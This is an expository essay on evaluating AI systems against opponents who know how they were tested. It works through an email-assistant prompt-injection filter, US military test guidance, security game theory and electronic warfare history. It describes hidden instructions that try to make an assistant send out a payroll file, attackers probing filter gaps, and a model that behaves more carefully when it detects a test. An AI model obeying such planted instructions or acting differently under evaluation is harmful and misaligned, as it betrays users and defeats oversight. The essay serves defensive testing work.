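# Testing AI systems against opponents who know how they were tested

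## What a test can show when an opponent chooses the inputs

Test and evaluation (T&E) means running a system under chosen conditions and judging from the results whether it is fit for use. A carmaker drives prototypes over icy roads, and a hospital tries a diagnostic program on old scans before using it on new patients. Testers cannot try every road or every scan, so they generalise from a sample. Doing so assumes that the conditions of use do not react to the test, just as snowfall does not change when an engineer publishes the results of a braking trial. This assumption holds so often that people seldom state it.

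Many AI systems are used where somebody gains if they fail. In these settings it is unsafe to assume that the inputs a system meets in use will resemble those in its tests, because a fraudster, a spy or an enemy army can find out what the testers tried and do something else. An anticipating opponent is one who learns or guesses how a system was tested and acts accordingly.

### A filter that passes its test

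Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that reads their email, searches company files and drafts replies. Some incoming emails contain instructions for the assistant that the employee can't see, such as a request in white text on a white background to send the payroll file to an outside address. The company buys a filter that reads the text of each message and blocks suspicious ones. To test it, engineers draw 1,000 harmful messages at random from last year's mail, and the filter misses 20 of them. That is a miss rate of 2%, with a margin of error of just under one percentage point at 95% confidence.

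The 2% miss rate was calculated correctly, and the filter will miss about one harmful message in fifty next year if the harmful mail resembles last year's. But the assistant also reads calendar invitations, which the filter does not scan. The sample contained no harmful invitations because no attacker had thought of using one last year. An attacker who learns of this gap will put his instructions in an invitation, and all of them will reach the assistant. He might learn of it from the vendor's own description of the test, or by sending a dozen harmless trial messages and watching which ones the assistant acts on. The 2% is an average over attacks that other people chose, while this attacker needs only one kind of attack that the filter misses. A sample of last year's mail ten times as large would only have made that average more precise.

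The test regime is the set of inputs, conditions, attack methods, scoring rules and pass mark that define a test. Here, that means the 1,000 old messages, the decision to look only at message text, and whatever miss rate the company had agreed to accept. A blind spot is a kind of input or condition that the regime leaves out and that the system fails on, such as the invitations. If the engineers also left out mail in Portuguese but the filter handles it well, that omission is not a blind spot, because an attacker can't use it.

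How serious a blind spot is depends on who might exploit it. Testers describe that opponent in a threat model, which covers what the opponent wants, knows and can do, and what resources they have. For the filter, the threat model might describe a criminal who wants the payroll file, has read the vendor's brochure, can email any employee but cannot log in, and will give up after a week. If the same criminal also has a copy of the filter to practise on, the old test result may be of very little use.

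In a static attack, the attacker or tester chooses the inputs, such as last year's messages, before seeing the defence under test. In an adaptive attack, they design or revise the inputs using knowledge of the defence or its responses, for example by rewording a blocked message until a version gets through. A defence can do well against static attacks and badly against adaptive ones, so a test score means little unless the reader knows which kind the testers used.

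The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of target tasks, in which the attacker gets what he wants. The two shares can differ widely. An attacker with ten goals might send 1,000 messages, of which 20 succeed and together achieve nine of the goals. His success rate is then 2% per attempt but 90% per task.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are different kinds of attack on language models. In a jailbreak, a user's input gets the model to do something its developer has tried to prevent, as when an employee asks for a poison recipe as part of a story. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim, because hidden instructions in the material the model reads, such as the white text in the email, make it act against the user's intent.

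Security engineers judge whether a defence can survive an informed opponent by Kerckhoffs's principle, named after a nineteenth-century cryptographer, which is that a system should stay secure even when the opponent knows everything about it except a replaceable key. A mail server that accepts only messages signed with a secret key meets this standard. An attacker who has read all its code still can't forge a signature, and if the key leaks, the owner can issue another. A filter that works only as long as no attacker thinks of using calendar invitations fails the standard, because the owner has to find and close the gap in coverage and can't just replace it like a leaked key.

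### Outsiders, suppliers and the system itself

An outsider attacks a system in use that he had no part in building. He learns about it by reading documents, buying or stealing it, or probing it. The criminal with the calendar invitation and an air force facing an enemy's new radar are both outsiders. In electronic warfare, the outsider's means of defeating a sensor or weapon, such as jamming or decoys, is called a countermeasure. A counter-countermeasure is a means of defeating the countermeasure.

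A supplier may instead design the system to pass the test. A supplier who obtained the 1,000 test messages could train the filter to recognise those and little else. The standard remedy is a held-out test, whose items the tester keeps secret from the developer and the public.

The system itself can also behave differently under test. A model that detects signs of an evaluation, such as implausible company names, might act more carefully than it would in real use, even if nobody intended that. Keeping the test items secret does little to prevent this, because the model still receives every item when the test runs. The tester needs a test that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary work.

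The main case is the outsider, who can keep looking for gaps as long as the system is in service and can use anything he learns about the test. Testers imitate him with a red team, a group assigned to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it as a real opponent would.

### How armed forces divide up testing

Armies and air forces buy equipment that an enemy will try to defeat, and they have written rules for testing it. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes the traditional division between developmental and operational testing. Developmental testers check whether a design meets its technical specifications and its contract. Operational testers give the system to representative personnel, in conditions as close to combat as they can arrange, and find out whether those people can carry out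 the mission. For aircraft, these have been separate phases, and a design that fails the operational phase goes back to the developmental one.

The committee concluded that processes built on this clean split fail for AI. A deployed model is certain to meet conditions that were absent from its training data. Its owners must keep monitoring and retraining it, and they must evaluate each retrained model on both the old and new conditions.

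The US Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 (DoD, 2024) sets out three levels of testing for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It covers operational testing and live fire testing, which concerns survivability and lethality. Testers may examine the model alone for accuracy and robustness to hostile inputs, bearing in mind that two training runs on the same data can produce different models. They must then examine the model as part of the whole system, on the planned hardware and with its human operators, because compressing a model to fit a smaller computer may change what it does. Operational testing proper assesses whether the system and its users together accomplish the mission.

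In the email example, these levels would be the filter alone, the filter connected to the mail system and the assistant, and a month of ordinary office use in which somebody tries to steal the payroll file. Testing at the model level cannot reveal the invitation gap, however many messages the engineers try, because invitations never reach the filter. To find the gap, somebody has to look at the connected system and list what else the assistant reads.

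DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. The reasons include unpredictable outputs, opaque models, sensitivity to small changes in input and the fast pace at which developers change configurations. Together these make it hard to generalise from particular tests. An opponent makes these problems worse, because he can easily try small input changes that might alter the model's behaviour, and can always look for failures in cases the tests did not cover.

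### What US guidance requires about the enemy

DoD's manual provides for a held-out test. Developers and testers share an ordinary test dataset, which may come from the same population as the training data. The testers also keep an independent dataset that shares no items with the other datasets and that developers never receive. It has to represent operational conditions, use existing scenarios such as those for defence planning, and include examples unlike the training data. It should also grow over time.

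This is a sensible guard against a supplier who prepares for the test, but it offers less protection against an outside attacker. A dataset is a fixed set of inputs, so any attacks in it are static, and an attacker can choose inputs outside the department's planning scenarios.

Live fire testing addresses hostile action more directly. DoD requires it to include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Poisoning is tampering with the data used to train or test a model, evasion is deceiving a model in operation, and interrogation is querying it to obtain information. Interrogation involves an opponent who learns about the system, but the manual has no matching provision for an opponent who learns about the test. It also does not specify how much the simulated attacker should know, how long he may keep trying, or whether he may revise his attack after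 it fails. The manual refers testers to a companion manual, 5000.99, for survivability procedures, and some of this may belong there.

Cyber testers work under rules that come closer to simulating an adaptive opponent. Under the Department of War's manual *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation*, in force since February 2026, teams independent of the developers attack a system with the tactics of representative threats, intending to disrupt its mission. They draw on current threat intelligence and the results of earlier cyber tests, so the attack can improve from one round to the next. The manual lists new attack methods and new enemy capabilities among the reasons to reassess the risks. As a compromise, attackers and defenders collaborate during test events to make the best of limited testing time, though a real enemy would offer no such help. The manual covers defence systems in general,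 treats AI mostly as one specialism in which a test team may need an expert, and does not replace operational testing.

The larger gap is that DoD excluded generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) from Manual 5000.101 until test procedures for them mature. DoD also left the issues specific to generative AI for later releases of its guidebook. An email assistant built on a language model would therefore fall outside the manual. Such systems are already a practical concern for the department. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported 378 AI uses across the department as of February. The uses GAO examined included agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps on their own and today usually run on language models.

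### Whether newer guidance has replaced these documents

As far as public lists show, the Department of War had not revised Manual 5000.101 or the February 2025 guidebook on AI testing by the middle of 2026. Its official list of manuals, *DoW Issuances*, still carried the manual in July 2026 with no change recorded. In June, the guidebook was the latest entry on AI testing in the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, but the log is weaker evidence because it omits the cyber manual of February 2026. The department has also posted a separate guidebook, dated September 2025, on developmental testing of autonomous systems (DoD, 2026).

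According to GAO, the department planned as of March 2026 to revise its weapon-system test policies by the end of the year. The revisions may not add anything new about hostile opponents, because the recommendation behind them is about faster, iterative testing with digital replicas of the system.

The U.S. Congress went further in the annual defence authorisation act, ordering a standard framework for assessing AI models across the Department of Defense (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, 2025). The framework is due by 1 June 2027 and must include test procedures and security requirements. The department must have assessed its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. Congress left a team under the department's chief AI officer to decide what sort of attacker the test procedures should assume. That officer's organisation has since become the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD’s frontier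 AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the office has removed most of its leadership positions from its public website.

All three test documents described above are public. An enemy can read in them which families of attack American testers have to try, and that the testers' withheld datasets draw on existing planning scenarios, but the documents don't include the scenarios or the results. It is not obvious how much this helps him. The Pentagon has lately been publishing less about its tests. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported the end of a public series of reports in August, along with cuts to the independent testing office that the Pentagon defended as a way to save money.

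This leaves open how testers should plan, run and renew an evaluation if they expect an opponent to study it and attack whatever it left out. It is also unclear whether publishing the protocol reveals a weakness the opponent would not otherwise have found, or mostly reveals what he could have learned by probing the system himself.

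## How a known gap changes the odds

Suppose the engineers testing the email assistant list ten kinds of attack on it, such as white text, calendar invitations and booby-trapped spreadsheets. Each kind succeeds in 20% of attempts. The engineers have time to test and repair five kinds, and each repair cuts that kind's success rate to 2%. An opponent who picks a kind at random now succeeds 11% of the time, halfway between the two rates. An opponent who knows which five they repaired picks one of the other five and succeeds 20% of the time, the same rate as before the repairs.

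The 11% holds only if the opponent can't work out the list. If the engineers chose the five best-known attacks, he can probably guess them. If they chose the five at random and told nobody, his first try succeeds 11% of the time, whichever kind he picks.

Few attackers stop after one try, though. Suppose the tries are independent. With the list, an attacker's ten tries all fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, so he gets in at least once 89% of the time. Without the list, he does best to try each kind once. Five of those tries each fail with probability 0.8 and the other five with probability 0.98, so all ten fail 30% of the time and he gets in 70% of the time. The table gives his chance of at least one success, and its last column covers a different way of using the same effort.

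| Tries | Five kinds repaired, opponent has the list | Five kinds repaired, list secret | Effort spread over all ten kinds, plan published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 11% | 11% |
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 44% |
| 10 | 89% | 70% | 69% |
| 20 | 99% | 91% | 90% |

Secrecy lowers the opponent's chance of succeeding at least once by the most percentage points when he has about half a dozen tries, and by little when he has twenty. The effect may be easier to think of as delay. An opponent with the list needs five tries on average to get his first success, and one without it needs just under nine, so keeping the list secret adds about four tries. That is a long delay if each try takes a week and risks arrest, but almost none if he can send a thousand emails overnight.

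These figures also hold only if he learns nothing as he goes. He is ten times as likely to succeed with an unrepaired kind as with a repaired one, so after his first success he can be 91% sure that he has found a gap. If he uses the same kind again, he succeeds 18% of the time, nearly as often as someone with the list.

For the last column, the engineers spread their effort evenly. Five full repairs would take 18 points off each of five kinds, or 90 points in all. Spreading those points over all ten kinds takes nine off each and leaves every kind at 11%. Publishing this plan does no harm, because all the opponent's options are equally good and he gains nothing from reading it. Even when published, it does as well as the uneven plan kept perfectly secret, and slightly better after several tries.

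This assumes that half a repair gives half the benefit. Some repairs can't be divided that way. For example, the filter either scans invitations or it doesn't. If half the effort brought each kind down no lower than 15%, the even plan would be better than relying on a list that leaked and worse than relying on one that stayed secret. On a first try, it would be the better choice if the engineers put the chance of a leak above four in nine.

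### The average and the worst case

The same comparison works for any number of kinds. Write f₁, f₂ and so on for the rates at which the kinds succeed after repair, and w₁, w₂ and so on for the share of attacks that belong to each kind. An ordinary test estimates the average:

average = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

An opponent who knows the rates gets something else:

worst case = the largest f among the kinds he can reach

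The worst case is never lower than the average. The difference between them is how much an opponent gains on a single try by knowing the test. That gain was nine points for the uneven plan and zero for the even one.

A company can improve the average for years without improving the worst case. If the engineers repair nine of the ten kinds, a random attacker's success rate falls to 3.8%, but an informed attacker still succeeds 20% of the time. His success rate falls only when the engineers improve the worst remaining kind.

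The maximum includes only the kinds of attack the criminal can reach. If the company stops the assistant from reading calendar invitations, attacks through invitations drop out of the maximum, even if the company hasn't fixed the underlying weakness. The threat model determines which kinds the maximum includes, so an error in it, such as assuming that the criminal can't log in, can make the worst case look better than it is.

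### Committing first

Game theorists call this arrangement a Stackelberg game. One player, the leader, commits to a plan, and the other, the follower, sees it and makes his best reply. The leader works out the follower's best reply to each plan she could adopt, then chooses the plan whose best reply hurts her least. In the ten-attack example, she chooses the even plan. The ten rates must add up to at least 110 percentage points, so under any plan at least one attack has a rate of 11% or higher, and an informed opponent can choose that attack.

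In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved that a player who moves first in full view does at least as well in equilibrium as she would if both players moved at once, provided she can commit to probabilities. But their comparison assumes that an opponent who can't see her plan would still reason his way to a good reply. Against an opponent who would otherwise have blundered, she might still do better by keeping her plan secret.

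Inspection games show where the advantage comes from. In these games, an inspector with too few visits tries to stop someone from breaking the rules, as in arms control or tax auditing. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a general version. In a small case, an inspector has one visit in two months. A plant operator gains 1 if he diverts nuclear material unseen and loses 1 if the inspector catches him. She loses 1 if he gets away with it and 0.5 if she catches him, since even a caught violation means inspection failed to deter him.

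The solution is for her to announce that she will visit in the first month with probability one third, and to let a roulette wheel decide. If the operator diverts material in the first month, he has two chances in three of gaining 1 and one chance in three of losing 1, which is worth a third on average. If he waits, he has one chance in three of being able to cheat safely in the second month because she has used up her visit, which is also worth a third. Cheating early is therefore no better for him than waiting, and it becomes worse if she raises the probability very slightly. Her expected loss is one third. Without a credible announcement it would be two thirds, because the operator would then cheat in the first month two times out of three.

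The inspector publishes the odds of a visit but keeps the draw secret until the day. The draw works like the replaceable key in Kerckhoffs's principle, since she can draw again next year. However, the operator can count her visits, and once she has made her only one, he is certain to cheat. A company that announces the end of its testing programme puts its attackers in much the same position.

### Randomised patrols at Los Angeles airport

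Los Angeles airport police have used a system of this kind since August 2007. They had too few officers to put a checkpoint on every inbound road or a dog team in every terminal, and they had previously alternated checkpoints in a way that a patient observer can learn. James Butts, a senior airport police official, told Route Fifty in *LAX goes reliably random* (2008) that terrorists can spend 18 to 36 months watching a target.

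*Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes the software that replaced the old routine. The police are the leader, and each possible attacker knows the probability of a checkpoint on each road but not where the checkpoints will be today. The software weighs the damage an attack would do at each place, the chance of catching the attacker there, and a guess at how likely each type of attacker is. It then computes the best set of probabilities and draws a schedule from them. With two checkpoints, two important roads and one minor one, it might cover both important roads 70% of the time and each of the other two pairs of roads 15% of the time.

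In the researchers' calculations, three dog teams on a weighted schedule did better than six teams that went to all terminals with equal probability. For one Friday, the three teams scored 1.37 and the six scored −1.47. These scores come from the same payoffs that the software optimises, so they show that the arithmetic works but provide little evidence about real terrorists. Police also made several arrests at the scheduled checkpoints, mostly of people bringing weapons in by car, but nobody knows how many the old routine would have caught. *AI for Social Impact* (2020), a later review by the project's team, acknowledged that evaluation is difficult because attacks are so rare.

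In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) found that the police often don't need to know whether an attacker is watching. If a team that can cover several targets could equally well cover only some of them, the best plan against an attacker who watches is also an equilibrium plan against one who can't. The airport problem meets this condition. The result fails much more often when an attacker can hit several targets at once, which is normal for someone attacking software. In *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal against Diligent Attackers*, Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014) proved that, in games where one side's loss is the other's gain, planning for a perfectly informed attacker is also nearly optimal against one who has made only a reasonable number of observations.

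Real attackers don't always choose well, and a defender can sometimes exploit that. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) reports controlled experiments in which defenders did better when their models allowed for imperfectly rational opponents. This approach is useful when there is good evidence about how the opponent errs, but without that evidence it is safer to assume the opponent will choose well.

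Choosing at random spreads protection evenly when it comes in units that can't be divided. If the engineers could redraw the five repaired kinds at random before every attempt, the opponent would face the same 11% odds each time as under the even plan, however much he had learned. But engineers would be foolish to undo a repair just to keep people guessing, whereas police can send the dogs to another terminal tomorrow. The opponent therefore has months to discover which five kinds the engineers chose. Randomising suits the parts of a defence that staff can easily change, such as which messages a human reviewer reads in full this week.

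### Fixed defences and repaired ones

The engineers have made one round of repairs so far. Ideally, they would continue until no kind of attack works, but there is a theoretical argument that this is impossible. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) adapted Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI guardrails, the rules and filters meant to block forbidden prompts. He concluded that any fixed set of guardrails lets at least one forbidden prompt through.

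His proof starts from the fact that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since putting a harmless sentence in front of one makes another. For any large number n, the statement "no program of n bits or fewer prints this prompt" is true of infinitely many of them, because there are only finitely many programs that short. Suppose a checker could verify the statement for even one prompt. Somebody could then write a program that goes through every prompt and every possible proof until the checker verifies the statement for some prompt, and then prints that prompt. The program consists of a fixed core and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, so for large n it is shorter than n bits. But it prints a prompt that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify such a statement.

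The unprovable truth is about how far a prompt can be compressed. A filter can block a prompt without determining this, and the proof doesn't show why the unprovability would make a filter miss an attack. A filter that blocks every message misses no attacks, though it would be useless. Vassilev makes a more persuasive, informal argument that every useful fixed defence misses something. People can disguise a request in endless ways, and modern models accept such long prompts that nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

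Vassilev still recommends searching continually for new attacks and updating the rules to cover them. His proof doesn't show how to find the prompt that gets through, and a prompt that got past the old rules may fail against the updated ones.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, worked out what that advice can achieve. They let the defence change between rounds of testing, and assume that each open attack has at least some fixed chance ε of discovery in every round, that the defender repairs whatever she discovers, and that no later update undoes a repair. If N attacks are open initially, the chance that any is still open after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)ᵗ, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. For the five unrepaired kinds in the example, with a 10% chance of finding each one per round, it takes 44 rounds to reach 95% confidence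 that none is left, which means ten months of weekly rounds or eleven years of quarterly ones.

This doesn't contradict the incompleteness argument, which is about a defence at a single moment. Suppose there is an endless list of attacks, and a defence covers the first attack after one round, the first two after two rounds, and so on. The defence is incomplete after every round, but it eventually covers any given attack on the list.

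An attacker needs only one attack that the defender has not yet covered. Majumdar and Chavan therefore separate two cases. If the list of possible attacks is finite, the defender eventually covers all of them. If the list keeps growing, because the model accepts longer conversations or gets new tools, the defender eventually covers each attack but may never have all of them covered at once. Many deployed AI systems look more like the second case.

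Further training can weaken protections that a model already had, so old attacks have to be rerun to check that the model still blocks them. Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing collection of attacks that every new version must block. They would also include harmless messages that it must let through, so that a filter that blocks everything would fail.

The second half of their paper is the Stackelberg game proper. The defender pays for two capabilities: finding vulnerabilities before an attacker does, and repairing them quickly after a break-in. The attacker sees how good she is at both and decides how hard to search. He gives up when

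discovery rate × repair rate ≥ (value of a working exploit × search productivity) ÷ cost of search

In an illustrative example that is not fitted to real attacks, the attacker gets in 50% of the time at the starting rates. Doubling one of the two rates lowers this to 29%, and doubling both makes the search no longer worthwhile for him. If the search costs him half as much, the product of the two rates must be twice as high to deter him. The defender may sensibly stop short of deterring him, since the last part of the protection can cost more than the break-ins it prevents.

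The attacker in this game learns how quickly the defender finds and fixes gaps, and knowing this can deter him. He doesn't learn which gaps are open today, which is the information in the list from the ten-attack example.

### Loosening the assumptions

The calculation with ten kinds treats every try as independent. Suppose instead that each kind either always works against this company or never does, and that the 20% and 2% are the chances that it works. Repeating a failed attack is then useless, and an opponent who tries all ten kinds has a 70% chance of getting in with or without the list, because the list only tells him where to start. Real attacks fall between these two cases. Identical copies of an email tend to fail together, while an attacker who varies each attempt, which AI tools make easier, comes closer to independent tries. The defender can also limit the number of tries. If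 she locks him out after three, secrecy keeps much of its value, because he gets in 49% of the time with the list and 30% without it.

A repair may stop more attacks than the calculation assumes. If the white-text repair makes the filter ignore any instruction addressed to the assistant, the spreadsheet attack may stop working too. Majumdar and Chavan show how many rounds this could save. If one of 100 attacks turns up at random in each round and each repair covers only that attack, the defender needs 519 rounds on average to repair them all. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair covers a whole family, she needs 29 on average. A repair may also be less effective than it seems. The 2% might apply only to the wordings that the engineers tried, and an attacker who studies the repair may do much better, though it would take experiments to find out how much.

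Some successful attacks also do more harm than others. Suppose one kind of attack exposes the payroll file and does twice the damage of any other. Under the even plan, the opponent would choose that one. The engineers should equalise the expected damage by lowering the payroll attack's chance of success to about 6% and leaving the other nine at about 12%. The airport software guards some terminals more than others for the same reason.

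The most doubtful assumption is that the engineers' ten kinds are all there are. Suppose they never thought of calendar invitations, and these get through every time. The worst case is then 100%, however they divide their effort among the ten known kinds. Publishing the even plan can now help an attacker, because one who knows about invitations can see that they aren't on the list. The engineers have to spend some of their effort looking for an eleventh kind, even though that slightly weakens the defenses against the known ten.

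## What electronic warfare shows about tests an enemy can answer

The engineers in the email example have to imagine their opponent, but armed forces have faced real opponents in electronic warfare, the contest over radar, radio and guidance signals, for more than eighty years. They have often learned in combat what their tests had left out.

A radar measures an aircraft's distance by sending out radio pulses and timing their echoes. The aircraft can carry a jammer, which either hides the echo in noise on the radar's frequency or sends back false echoes that make the aircraft appear to be somewhere else. The radar's designers may respond with a counter-countermeasure, such as making the radar change frequency many times a second. If the other side then builds a jammer that changes frequency just as fast, the designers have to find another defense.

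Air & Space Forces Magazine's *With Waveforms and Wits* (1987) follows this cycle from the 1960s. Radar-guided missiles forced pilots to fly low, where hills and the curve of the earth hid them. Soviet designers then gave their fighters pulse-Doppler radar, which uses the shift in an echo's frequency to distinguish a moving aircraft from the ground beneath it. Some newer Soviet missile batteries used monopulse radar, which gets distance and direction from a single echo. This radar can also find the direction of simple jamming noise, so a pilot who used a Vietnam-era jammer against one of these batteries might have helped it find him.

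The physicist R. V. Jones described an earlier series of moves in a 1947 lecture, reprinted in the CIA's *Scientific Intelligence*. In 1940, German bombers followed radio beams to British cities at night. Jones, then the only scientist in British air intelligence, worked out what the beams were, and the RAF had jammers ready when the bombers came in force. The Germans took about two months to realise that the beams were being jammed, then switched to a more accurate system. The British found its frequencies, but a technical error made their jamming useless until almost the end of the year, after Coventry had been bombed. A third system failed on the first night the Germans relied on it to mark targets. Jones had worked it out months earlier, partly from an anonymous letter that reached the British embassy in Oslo in 1939.

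### Foil that both sides had invented

A metal strip about half as long as a radar's wavelength gives a strong echo, and a cloud of such strips can hide the aircraft among them. Germany's Giant Würzburg radar worked at 570 megahertz, a wavelength of about 53 centimetres, so the British cut their strips to 27 centimetres. They had worked out the scheme, code-named Window, by early 1942 but held it back for more than a year.

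The British held back their foil strips because they feared the Luftwaffe would copy them and use them against British radar, according to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*. The Germans had also thought of foil and held it back for fear of teaching the British, so each air force was guarding a secret the other already had. *Düppel considerations* summarises a wartime German timetable that records a conference in January 1942 on how to counter the strips, which the Germans called Düppel.

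Fear of copying may not explain the whole delay. The Heinl Radio Business Letter (1945), a trade newsletter, took a fifteen-month gap as a sign of how complicated the scheme was to carry out. But Smithsonian Magazine's *Fred Whipple Figured Out How to Hide Airplanes From Enemy Radar* (2023) also gives it as the reason, and says the Allies changed their minds as their air superiority grew. That makes sense, because the fewer bombers Germany could send, the less the Allies had to lose if it copied the scheme.

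On the night of 24 July 1943, 791 British bombers attacked Hamburg, each dropping a bundle of 2,000 foil strips every minute. The USAF Test Pilot School's *Electronic Combat Systems* (1989), a textbook built around an Air Force pamphlet, says the strips created the equivalent of about 12,000 false aircraft on German radar. The bombers' loss rate fell from 5.4% to 1.5%, which meant losing 12 aircraft instead of about 43. The RAF estimated that foil saved at least 200 aircraft in its first two months. Using it earlier might not have saved aircraft at the same rate, because the British had fewer bombers in 1942 and the Germans would have started on a remedy sooner. Even so, the British seem to have lost many aircraft by holding foil back to keep it secret from the Germans, who already knew about it.

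The British correctly predicted that if they used foil against radar, the Germans would too. About six weeks after the British dropped it over Hamburg, German aircraft dropped it at Bizerte in Tunisia, making fewer than 50 aircraft appear on Allied radar as more than 200.

More surprisingly, the Germans had known about the weakness for at least eighteen months, and their radars still failed. Hitler had thought the war was won in 1940 and had sent many scientists into the army. He reversed this only after the Hamburg raids, and by the end of the war about half of German electronics research was going into defeating Allied countermeasures. The British had kept quiet about foil to stop the Germans from learning of it, but their silence probably delayed this research instead.

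Neither side could easily tell how well its measures worked. Allied bomber losses fell after jamming became routine, but Allied bombing had also destroyed many German guns, the Luftwaffe had almost stopped flying and the weather had changed. German gunners had orders to keep firing through the interference so that the Allies wouldn't notice its effect. German radar operators told Allied investigators only after the surrender that their network had been working at about a fifth of its normal effectiveness.

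### Missiles over Vietnam and the Middle East

In July 1965 the Soviet-built SA-2, a radar-guided missile, began shooting down American aircraft over North Vietnam. In the first months it destroyed one aircraft for every twelve missiles fired. American intelligence had predicted the threat fairly well, but according to the USAF Test Pilot School, the fighter squadrons had almost no jamming equipment. The bomber force had shut down its countermeasures test unit after deciding in 1959 to fly in below radar coverage instead. That summer the services set up task groups, the Navy handed the Air Force 50 jammers, and the Air Force lent the Navy a simulator of the SA-2's radar.

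*The EWTES (Echo Range) Story* (Williamson, 2000) is an insider's account of the test programme the Navy then began. The programme's first trials, in September 1966, used a simulator in New Hampshire that transmitted like the SA-2's radar but did not receive or track like it. Its makers had built it only to see how countermeasure equipment responded to the signal. It could therefore show that a jammer had detected the signal, but was a poor guide to whether the jammer would deceive the SA-2's radar.

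By July 1968 the Navy had a proper range in the California desert, later called Echo Range, with better simulators of two versions of the radar. Aircraft flew against them using jammers, foil and violent manoeuvres, while a computer worked out where up to nine imaginary missiles would have gone. The aircraft also carried radio beacons that showed their true positions, so the testers could measure how far each aircraft had thrown off the radar.

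The engineers had to guess at much of the Soviet design. Intercepted signals showed how a radar transmitted, but not how sensitive its receiver was or what counter-countermeasures its designers had built in. When specialists disagreed about whether a newer radar, the Low Blow, could filter out objects that weren't moving, the engineers gave their simulator a filter they could switch on and off. They learned a year or two later that the real radar had one, but by then it hardly mattered which specialists were right, because the engineers had been able to test both ways.

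Navy pilots took the resulting tactics to Vietnam, combining jamming and foil with a steep diving turn. The tactics had a reputation for saving many lives, but Williamson thought it difficult or impossible to say how many.

The missile crews also adapted. Their radars gave off a signal just before a launch, and the Wild Weasels, the American airmen who hunted them, listened for it. According to the 1987 account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the crews began to send the signal when they had no intention of firing. They also fired missiles in an aircraft's general direction with the tracking radar off, then turned it on at the last moment to correct the course. Even an exact copy of the radar would not have revealed these tricks, because only the operators' behavior had changed. To foresee them, the testers would have needed people at the simulator who were trying to win and were free to ignore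 the usual procedure.

Israel's losses in October 1973 had a different cause. Its air force could use countermeasures to the SA-2 and SA-3 that had worked over Vietnam, and flares against the SA-7, a small heat-seeking missile. But Egypt and Syria also had the SA-6, whose radars operated in a radio band that Soviet designers had never used before. When Israeli pilots flew lower to try to get below its coverage, they came within range of the ZSU-23-4, a mobile anti-aircraft gun. Israel lost many aircraft before it adjusted its equipment and tactics and obtained jamming pods and foil dispensers from the United States.

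War is a harsher trial than any test range, but in Vietnam the Americans could only try out countermeasures against weapons that the Soviet Union had sent there. The guns also did more damage because the missiles had forced pilots to fly low enough for the guns to hit them. Testing an aircraft against each weapon separately could have missed this. The USAF Test Pilot School doesn't say whether Soviet designers chose the new frequencies because they knew what the Americans could jam, but the SA-6 would have surprised the Israelis whatever the reason.

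### Testing against one's own equipment

American engineers designed the AIM-9P, a heat-seeking missile, to ignore decoy flares, and it did ignore American ones. The Air Force tested it against Soviet flares through Constant Peg, a secret unit that flew Soviet-built fighters in Nevada. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Constant Peg* says that Jack Manclark oversaw the programme from 1985 to 1987. In The National Interest's *A Secret U.S. Air Force Unit Flew Captured Russian MiG Fighters*, he recalls that the CIA gave the unit a flare dispenser from a Soviet Su-25 shot down in Afghanistan, and that mechanics got it working on a MiG-21. He said Soviet flares were "dirty" and differed from American ones in brightness, burn time and spacing. The missile homed in on them, and the Air Force had to redesign its seeker.

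This mistake, assuming that an opponent's equipment or thinking resembles one's own, is called mirror-imaging. The Soviet flares were different because other people made them, and nothing in Manclark's account suggests that the Soviet Union designed them with the AIM-9P in mind. An engineer who tests an email filter only on attacks that he and his colleagues wrote takes the same risk.

A tester's own equipment is sometimes a fair substitute for the enemy's. A declassified American memorandum, *F-4B and F-8 Flare Effectiveness Against the ATOLL (AA-2)*, describes the Soviet Atoll missile as an accurate copy of the early American Sidewinder, so analysts could simulate it from data they already had. The Air Force still tested real Atolls, and a report by its Foreign Technology Division (FTD (1974)) describes trials of standard American flares against them and against American Falcon missiles.

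In 2017 a newer Sidewinder, the AIM-9X, missed a Syrian Su-22 that had released flares, and the American pilot then shot the aircraft down with a radar-guided missile. The Dupuy Institute's *Why did the AIM-9X Sidewinder Miss?* (2017) repeats a magazine's suggestion that engineers had again tuned the missile against American flares. This is speculation, and a single miss could have many causes.

A much more expensive case of mirror-imaging began in 1981. Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, complained that the services designed jammers only against Soviet equipment already or nearly in use, so their designs were out of date from the start. He sensibly told them to prepare for the equipment the Soviet Union was likely to have in future. About fifty electronics executives joined officials on a committee to predict what that would be.

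*How Electronic Countermeasures Went Wrong* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1989) describes American jammers designed for the wrong kind of Soviet radar processor. American radars were moving from analog to digital signal processing, and planners expected Soviet radars to do the same. They wanted jammers that could upset the processor inside an enemy radar before the enemy launched a missile. But the Soviet Union kept relying mainly on analog processors, which could support strong defenses against jamming, and the American devices couldn't disrupt them.

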